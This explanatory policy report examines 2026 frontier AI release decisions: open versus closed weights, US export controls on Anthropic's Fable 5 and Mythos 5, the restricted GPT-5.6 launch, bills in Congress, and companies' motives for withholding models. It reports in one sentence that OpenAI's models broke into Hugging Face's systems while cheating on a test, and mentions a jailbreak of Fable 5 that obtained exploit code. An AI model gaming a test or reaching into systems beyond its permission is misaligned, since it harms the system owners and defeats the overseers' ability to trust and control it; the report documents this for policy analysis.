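| 5. Consider new defences | How easily could defenders respond? | Fairly easily, because they could use the models too and knew their own systems better |
| 6. State the assumptions | What has to remain true? | Defenders keep better tools and use them, and stronger models don't greatly favour attackers |

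They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also compared open models with closed ones. The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse but might miss it, because an attacker's request to find a flaw looks much like a defender's.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One of the six was the discussion of cyberattacks in a paper by Seger and colleagues, who oppose publishing the weights of the riskiest future models. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't establish that open models make the danger worse.

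The 2024 answer can't be applied to the models of 2026 without rechecking its assumptions. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found makes the assumption in step 6 about stronger models much less certain. The other assumption, that defenders have better tools, holds only if they get such a model before attackers do, and limited release is one way to arrange that. The framework can therefore support giving a model to defenders first and publishing its weights once they have had time to fix the flaws it finds.

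The result also depends on which existing tools are used for comparison. The attack code that Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 added almost no danger, because every other model Anthropic tested could write it. Publishing the weights of Mythos 5.2 would probably add much more, at least until another developer released something equally capable. Comparing each new model only with the last one also risks missing a large increase in danger that builds up over a series of releases, each adding a little.

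### If a released model turns out to be dangerous

Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone with enough skill can remove their safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this argument, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) identifies the company as the industry's clearest public sceptic of frontier open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues accept both facts about published weights.

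They reply that closed models have unreliable safeguards too. Users can find jailbreaks, and when a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model, that training can weaken its refusals. A fair comparison is between open weights and closed models as they actually work. Keeping weights private also doesn't prevent every serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test.

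Supporters also argue that the best place to stop many harms is outside the model. The same request for a persuasive email could come from a charity or a fraudster, but an email filter can check where the resulting message came from and where its links lead. Basdevant and colleagues conclude that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model, so testing the model alone isn't enough. Software updates and laws against fraud also work regardless of which model a criminal used.

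This reply is convincing for familiar harms with good defences, such as spam. It is much weaker for harms that nobody foresaw or that society can't defend against quickly, and those are the cases where being able to withdraw a model is most valuable. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover unknown dangers.

### Where supporters draw a line

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image generators added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person. Many of these generators already ran on phones and laptops, so it was too late to stop them spreading. The researchers instead supported action against versions made specially to produce such images and against people who distribute the images.

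They would also consider measures against other kinds of misuse if research showed a large enough marginal risk, starting with stronger defences for likely targets. They opposed making developers responsible for everything people do with published weights, since developers can't see or control that use.

Other supporters of openness have reservations about publishing everything. In another foreword to Stinckwich and colleagues' report, Stephanie Hung and Antonio Zaballos of the Asian Development Bank warn that requiring all training data and weights to be open could enable misuse and harm the public interest. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* favors targeted legal and commercial measures over sweeping restrictions.

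Kapoor and colleagues don't specify how capable a model would have to be before its developer should keep the weights private. They say their framework alone can't settle that question, because it measures the added risk without weighing it against the benefits of release or the drawbacks of withholding the model. The developer of a model that can find flaws in well-protected software would still have to decide how much added risk those benefits justify.

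## The case for letting governments decide who gets access

If criminals use a language model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients suffer from a release decision they had no part in. Supporters of public control think no company should make such decisions alone, however careful it is. They disagree about how widely available the strongest models should be, but they want an elected government to have the final say.

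On September 16, 2026, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking Congress to let the government, instead of AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary agreements cover only what the companies allow. Even a sincere company has a conflict of interest. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was calling for a slower race while leading it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

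The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Supporters of early control don't want to wait for a similar disaster with AI, because a regulator created afterwards couldn't recall published model weights or undo an attack.

### Testing, approval and export control

Governments can control releases in several ways. Under voluntary testing, a company lets officials examine a model before release but can ignore their advice. Under an approval system, often called licensing, the company can't release the model until a regulator agrees. A middle option lets companies release models unless someone stops them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes this approach, with the government going to court to halt a dangerous model's development, internal use or release. Export controls restrict a model by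 its users' nationality or location, so a government can keep foreigners from using a model that its own citizens can use freely.

These ideas are older than the 2026 disputes. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts that period with Washington's later fear of overregulation. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the rule exempted all open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

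### The executive order of June 2

President Trump chose voluntary testing when he signed an executive order on June 2, 2026. Its text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only models with advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", using classified tests. Other agencies had 60 days to design a framework that would let a developer do three things:

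- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The public waited less than 90 days between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5.

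The order also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Companies had mostly left such organisations out of their own programmes. A government that decides who gets access can include organisations that need protection but have little commercial value to a developer.

The section of the order that sets up the framework also rules out using it to create a mandatory licensing system. But the Commerce Department has separate powers under export law, and it used them ten days later.

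### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched both models on June 9. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak of Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign nationals from using either model. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could apply to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

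Officials feared that hostile users would get past the models' safeguards. But every other model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code that the jailbreak had obtained from Fable. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also found the same software flaws. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, so foreigners could still get the same help from a model that the order didn't cover.

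Anthropic had an interest in this result, but an outside expert reached a similar conclusion. Alex Stamos, a Stanford University security specialist and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He told reporters "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. Stamos works for an AI security company, though ABC News reported that a broad group of experts shared his criticism.

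A defender of the order could reply that officials also had to consider future jailbreaks. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, so a more serious jailbreak might have unlocked much more dangerous abilities. That fear is reasonable, but it applies for as long as Fable is available, so it doesn't help officials decide when to intervene. Anthropic observed that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

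The government eased the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* that Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". On June 30 the government lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after nearly three weeks. Mythos 5 had returned first, but only to selected users, and some of Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for it.

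Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power for testing and help from its technical staff. It called for codified rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, and for a "durable, transparent process" so that defenders would know when they could rely on access to a model.

### The government's part in releasing GPT-5.6

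While Fable 5 was unavailable, the White House offices that deal with cybersecurity and with science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

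OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected to start with only about 20 companies. Accounts differ on who chose the companies. Axios reported that the government had approved each one's participation, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says OpenAI had told the government which partners were participating.

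The government was more cautious than OpenAI's policy required. In OpenAI's tests, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found faults in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below the "critical" level. OpenAI accepted the government's request as the fastest route to a wide release. It objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the defenders it was meant to help.

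The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

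The official was right about the executive order, which did not legally require OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product to an order that took effect immediately. A company in that position may treat a request as a requirement. RUSI described the controls on Anthropic as a reminder that the government can also compel companies to do what they offer to do voluntarily.

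The uncertainty continued after GPT-5.6's release. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun choosing which organisations could use the newest models, a decision it had previously left to the companies. CNBC's story, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes another official denial that the White House approves releases. By late July the review framework was nearly final, but Hess wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) that it was still unclear whether participation was truly voluntary.

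The administration had still not published the framework by October 13. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system and pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Who could block a release under the bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for testing advanced models. Each would also let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

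| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Grounds | Who would test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | The government, by withholding approval | Lack of the approval that an advanced model needs before release | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised, from Representative Lori Trahan | The government | Danger, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
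| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | The commerce secretary | Danger that seems unacceptable; models must also meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Under the MONITOR Act, a company needs a regulator's approval to release a model, so the regulator can stop a release by doing nothing, whereas under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to act to stop it. If the regulator is slow to notice a danger, an approval system therefore protects the public better than one that requires officials to step in, but a slow regulator would also keep harmless models from people who could use them.

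Lawmakers are still changing who could block a model's release under the FRONTIER Act. A June draft would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to stop a model that private testers had found too dangerous, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill. The version introduced on July 23 had sponsors from both parties, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would have let officials suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden some new state laws, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Trahan's revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it.

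The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three, and the only one with a Republican backer. It would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in under five months of 2026, so a company could release several generations of models before the full system took effect.

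Other bills deal with systems already running. In July, members of both parties proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Senator John Kennedy planned a similar bill in September, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators didn't expect the September proposals to advance.

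### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei wants the government to have the power to block releases, including his own company's. In June, he compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposed a regulator similar to the FAA. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only over these risks, and Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism.

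On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would also put evaluators inside companies and slow the use of new models to build their successors. The law would let officials block training as well as release, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei again rejected a general pause, partly because authoritarian governments might then build the most powerful AI first.

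Amodei's main argument for a law is that a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's behaviour. Amodei called the delay a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a law required every company to take the same precautions, none would fall behind by taking them.

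David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. He argued that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, while businesses that make many small, custom models can't. Amodei's June proposal partly addresses this by not requiring testing for models below the computing threshold. That would protect small developers, but it could also exempt small downloadable models, which some safety advocates consider dangerous.

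Sacks would instead rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Regulators then wouldn't have to predict which models will be dangerous, but compensation comes only after the harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any company can pay. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. Mowshowitz (2026) is otherwise critical of Amodei's essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but agrees that liability is vital and can't ensure safety alone.

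Some critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. Sacks made the opposite complaint, about heavy costs, but both critics think a company with so much at stake is poorly suited to write its own regulations.

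### China's talks about export controls

An American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. If a Chinese open-weight model can do what a restricted American model does, American restrictions mainly affect honest customers. The effectiveness of government control therefore depends partly on the Chinese government, which has reasons both to restrict its companies' models and to spread them.

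Chinese officials began private talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Baker McKenzie's *A Shifting AI Policy Landscape* described a possible policy of "selective openness", under which good models would be public and the best ones restricted. But in July, President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. Trivium China (2026) thought he wanted to use the popularity of Chinese models to draw other countries towards Chinese technology.

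Officials had not decided anything when Gradient Flow described the talks, and the publication did not expect Chinese open models to disappear. Keeping the most capable future models at home would limit what foreigners, including attackers, could get, but it couldn't withdraw weights that are already public.

### Whether officials would decide better

A public regulator could hold every American developer to the same standard, which no company can do alone, so that a cautious company wouldn't lose customers to a reckless one. It could also consider harm to people who aren't customers. These advantages depend on the regulator being skilled enough to judge the evidence and independent enough to ignore who made the model.

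The dispute over Fable 5 is weak evidence of the government's skill, since it acted on a jailbreak that gave users little they couldn't get elsewhere. More staff might help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that mandatory testing would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that, because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. The Washington Examiner article favours private testers, on the grounds that many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. Government review could also cause long delays. Amodei, who wants an approval regulator for AI, complains in the same June essay that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through review.

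There is more reason to worry about favouritism. Before the export controls, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. In June, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove pointed out that investors would have to consider whether the government might switch off the company's models. When Lutnick announced Fable's return, he wrote that officials had worked to ensure its "alignment" with American interests, a much broader test than resistance to jailbreaks.

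OpenAI's experience counts against the idea that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic. OpenAI had better relations with officials, yet it also had to restrict its new model. However, OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its own. Outsiders can't tell whether this reflects favouritism or only that OpenAI had involved officials earlier and hadn't yet released GPT-5.6 to the public, because the administration has published no criteria.

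RUSI argues that without a shared standard, each company negotiates alone, so the government can press harder on one already in political trouble. Companies also have a commercial reason to please officials, because early cooperation can help them win government contracts. Trump and other officials have supported taking public stakes in AI companies. A government that owned part of one developer while deciding when its rivals could release their models would have a financial interest in the result.

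Public rules would make favouritism easier to detect. RUSI contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, a published law that sets out the EU's powers to demand information about models and evaluate them. ARI's plan would require the government to persuade a court before it could halt a release, and Amodei's would limit the grounds to four risks. A government may have good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models on the answers. It could still publish which kinds of danger justify a delay and how a company can appeal.

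## Why companies withhold or release their models

It can be hard to tell why a company withholds a model, just as a government that delays one may be protecting the public or favouring a company it likes. Anthropic said it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but the company was also short of chips, worried about rivals copying its models, and reportedly preparing to sell shares. The motive matters because a company waiting for better safeguards should release its model once it has them, while one protecting a commercial lead may wait until the lead is gone.

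### What a company gains by withholding a model

A company can't use the same chips to answer customers and train its next model at the same time. The value of the use it gives up is called the opportunity cost. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, a business newsletter article, gives the example of Microsoft. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that its cloud business would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the chips that came online over two quarters, but the company kept some for its own products and research.

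Ordering more chips doesn't easily solve the problem, because a company has to commit to them long before it knows how much it will sell. Amodei said in February 2026 that if he bought chips for a boom in 2027 and it came a year late, his company would go bankrupt (Ma, 2026).

Withholding a model also keeps a useful tool from competitors. Models now write software and run experiments, so other AI developers are among the customers who could gain most from a better one. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) expected companies to guard models more closely as the models became better at research. They noted that Google already had a coding assistant, trained on the company's private data, that only its staff could use.

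Competitors also can't distil a model they can't send requests to. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Stratechery, preventing distillation would probably also let OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips more cheaply, because open-weight models would be worse and chips would therefore be less valuable to everyone who rents them.

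Restricting a model can also give its developer an advantage over companies that build applications. Cursor, a popular coding tool, lets customers switch between models from different developers. The Economist's *Release tension* (2026) observed that Cursor can't easily support a model it has no access to, so customers who want that model may move to the developer's own tool. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggested that a company with a narrow lead might sell only products built with its best model, and not the model itself. This would probably destroy its income from API customers. OpenAI's Sam Altman rejected the idea, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

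Fear of lawsuits and government action gives companies a selfish reason to be careful. In the S-1 it published in October, the document American companies file before first selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company could have to pay for whatever its insurers didn't. The June order against Fable 5 showed that a release can also bring sudden losses. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might now hesitate before launching its next model.

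Restricting a model has its own legal risks. Madhavi Singh warned in the online publication ProMarket that an exclusive group like Project Glasswing could break antitrust law.

Limiting access is also good publicity, because it suggests that a product is powerful and its maker is responsible. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners, and within days the board of an Asian bank had called in its chief executive to ask how to join, The Economist reported. But a company that builds its reputation on control has more to lose when control fails, as PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* noted. Anthropic had to investigate reports that unauthorised people had used Mythos.

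### What a company gains by releasing a model

A frontier model loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that companies therefore have very little time to recover their training costs. Each month of restriction uses up some of that time. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially.

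Investors add to the pressure to release models. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and it can pay for this only if its sales keep growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. That cash would let it keep one model off the market for a few months, but would cover less than a quarter of the planned spending.

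Customers also help a company improve its models. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, records of real use are the best source of better training data, and this is a major reason companies sell subscriptions so cheaply. The article cites an estimate that a $200 plan buys up to $8,000 of use from Anthropic, or $14,000 from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Companies don't necessarily train on everything they collect. Anthropic said it would not train on the Fable data it keeps for misuse checks.

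Recruitment could favour either withholding or releasing a model. A company with a valuable secret model needs strict security, such as cutting research networks off from the internet. Delaney and Acharya argue that this makes it harder to hire people used to Silicon Valley's open culture. But Stratechery credits Anthropic's reputation for caution with attracting researchers, many of them from OpenAI. Neither source gives figures, so it is hard to tell how much recruitment affects the decision.

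Finally, a rival's release of a similar model weakens both the commercial and the safety motives for waiting. The company that waits loses customers, and it no longer keeps the model's abilities from anyone who might misuse them. Google had been reluctant to release its chatbot, but did so within months of ChatGPT's launch.

### What 25 AI researchers expected

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers whether companies would sell a model that could significantly speed up AI research or keep it for themselves (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

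The team invited 182 people, of whom 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes. It found seven of them by searching for papers on AI that improves itself, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

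Of the twenty people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave a more complicated answer, for example that it would depend on the company. The table shows how many interviews included each reason. One person could mention several, including reasons on both sides.

| Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|
| **For keeping the model internal** | |
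| Selling it would help competitors | 12 |
| Computing power is limited | 10 |
| Others might copy or misuse it | 6 |
| **For releasing it** | |
| The company needs revenue and investment | 10 |
| Governments would intervene | 7 |
| The company's business model or culture favours release | 6 |
| Customers know their own fields better and would find valuable uses | 4 |
| The knowledge would spread anyway | 3 |

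Interviewees most often gave commercial reasons, both for withholding models and for releasing them. Six interviews mentioned copying or misuse, but not all of them were about safety, because this category includes both distrust of other users and fear of distillation. One PhD student predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and distil it themselves into cheaper models for customers. A start-up founder thought researchers overestimated how likely companies were to keep their models secret, because companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and so must show growing revenue.

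Ten people expected internal use, but Field and colleagues say in their summary that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve advanced coding or research systems for themselves. This prediction is broader, so the 17 could include some of the six with complicated answers, such as someone who thought a company would sell a weaker version and keep the full one. But ten and six make only 16, so at least one of the 17 must have expected public release or given no clear answer. Field and colleagues don't break the 17 down, so ten out of 20 is the safer figure to use.

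The study is a better guide to the arguments than to how common each opinion is. The participants were not a random sample, and the people most interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part. Field alone identified the reasons in the transcripts, and nobody repeated the work to check the counts. The team used Claude to sort participants by what they expected. The interviews took place before the restricted releases of 2026 and concerned a future research tool, so they don't show why any company withheld a particular model.

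### Selling computing power or using it for research

One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would need a very high price to sell that computing rather than use it for its own research.

Suppose a company has four identical blocks of chips for a month and has already paid for them. It can use each block either to serve customers, who will pay $3 million for it, or to run its model as a research assistant. The first block used for research brings the next model forward by four days, the second by two, the third by one and the fourth by half a day, because the company does the most useful experiments first. Each day gained is worth $1 million in later sales.

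The first block earns $4 million in research, so the company keeps it. The second would earn only $2 million, so the company sells it and the other two. Selling those three brings in $9 million, compared with $3.5 million from using them for research, so the company gains $5.5 million a month by offering the model to customers.

Competitors who can buy the model can use it in their own research and reduce the company's lead. The company should keep the model entirely to itself only if the reduced lead would cost it more than $5.5 million a month. The table shows how this limit changes in two other cases, again with invented numbers.

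| Case | Blocks used for research | Blocks sold | Monthly gain from selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 3 | $5.5 million |
| Each day gained is worth $2 million | 2 | 2 | $3 million |
| A rival releases an equal model and the price halves | 2 | 2 | $1.5 million |

In the second case, the race is closer and each day matters more. The company is now better off withholding the model if helping competitors would cost it more than $3 million. The result would be the same if a day were still worth $1 million but the model had become twice as good at research. This is why some researchers expect companies to withhold models as AI does more of the work of building AI.

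In the third case, the company earns less from customers, but it also no longer has a reason to keep its model secret, since competitors already have an equally good tool, so it should still sell access to it. A crowded market can therefore shift computing power towards research without leading companies to withhold their models.

The value of research is also much less certain than the value of a sale, because a customer pays now, while a research project might fail or produce a model that a rival beats. A company that needs cash this month may sell a block even when it expects research to be worth more.

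### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic had at least one reason besides safety for not offering Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026. In a March draft that it published by accident, the company called the model "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to become "much more efficient before any general release", as The Information reported. The company also warned in the draft about attacks by future models, so it had given both reasons before it announced the restriction.

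Anthropic was clearly short of computing power. Its annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and its services became less reliable as demand outgrew its servers. Amodei told Bloomberg that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, a rate equivalent to about 80-fold growth over a year.

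The price of Mythos Preview suggests that it used a lot of computing power. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as for Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time. Fable 5, released to the public in June, cost $10 and $50, according to Low (2026). By November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 and $40. The cost of a job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 fell from $37.50 with Mythos Preview to $15 with Fable 5 and $12 with the 5.2 models.

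This pattern is what one would expect if Anthropic had waited for a cheaper model before opening access. It isn't proof, because a price also includes profit, and a company can charge a small group of large customers more than the public would pay. Fable 5's usage limits in July are better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't serve everyone who wanted even this cheaper model. The shortfall would probably have been worse if Anthropic had opened access in April, when the shortage began.

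However, a chip shortage can't explain why Anthropic still restricts Mythos. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 have the same weights and the same price, and presumably need similar amounts of computing for the same job. If Anthropic only wanted to save chips, it would have no reason to let a customer use Fable but not Mythos. It makes this distinction only for certain abilities, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, which fits its safety explanation much better.

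Critics also saw the restriction as marketing. Altman compared it to announcing a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI. The AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's valuation rose after it called Mythos too dangerous to release, and that the company began selling a version of the model two months later. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he dismissed Anthropic's safeguards for Fable as "tacked" on.

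The publicity around Mythos was valuable to Anthropic, which was approaching an IPO. Three days after the model was announced, *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that withholding it could pay off for the company, then worth about $380 billion. But the rise in Anthropic's valuation doesn't show how much the restriction helped, because its sales were also growing extremely fast. They had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by the time it released Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*.

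The danger can be real even if withholding a model is also good marketing. Amodei said Mythos had found 271 new flaws in the Firefox browser, and maintainers of other widely used software fixed flaws that Anthropic reported. A week after Mythos, OpenAI announced restricted access to its own hacking model. It may have seen a similar danger, or it may have noticed how well exclusivity worked for Anthropic. Stratechery called Anthropic's style "disaster-porn-as-marketing" but still supported using Mythos to fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model.

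Anthropic's treatment of the results is more ambiguous. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that Anthropic initially required Glasswing members to keep their findings within the group, and later let them share findings with other companies, regulators and the public. It is sensible to keep a flaw secret until someone has fixed it, but withholding general lessons in defence mostly protects the members' advantage, so the later policy fits Anthropic's stated purpose better.

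Safety concerns and a chip shortage both seem to have contributed to the April restriction, and publicity was at least a welcome side effect. Since June, the shortage has explained how much people can use Fable better than safety has, but safety is still the better explanation for who can use Mythos.

### Why Meta stopped publishing its best models

Meta's commercial incentives once favoured open weights. In July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta could publish its Llama models without losing revenue because selling access to models wasn't its business. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026, the company launched Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI laboratory, and kept the weights private.

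Stratechery thought Meta was making a commercial mistake by not giving away its model. Meta earns its money from advertising and, unlike Google or Microsoft, has no cloud business to supply with chips. If it gave away a good model, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to charge less and compete harder for computing power. That would make it harder for them to offer free chatbots, leaving more of the consumer market to Meta.

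That advice depends on Meta continuing to make money mainly from advertising. Meta spends so heavily on data centres that it may want the option of selling its models, and it can't sell exclusive access to models anyone can download. Competitors also benefited from Llama. DeepSeek, for example, used Llama models to make some of the smaller versions of its reasoning model R1. Meta had more reason to accept this when it was trying to catch up by making its models the industry's standard.

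Safety is a less convincing explanation for why Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights. Customers could already buy stronger models, and by July anyone could download Kimi K3, which scored close to Anthropic's best public model. Publishing Muse Spark's weights after that would probably have added little risk. Meta also signed that month's open letter against early restrictions on downloadable models, which suggests it didn't consider such models too dangerous in general.

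Zuckerberg's concern may still have been sincere, because he was writing about much more capable future models. Meta might have adopted secrecy early because it expected to need it later, but that wouldn't be evidence that Muse Spark was dangerous.

### How to tell a safety motive from a commercial one

It is hard to infer a company's motive for withholding or releasing a model when the decision serves both safety and profit. Cases where the two conflict are better evidence of motive, particularly when the company accepts a loss.

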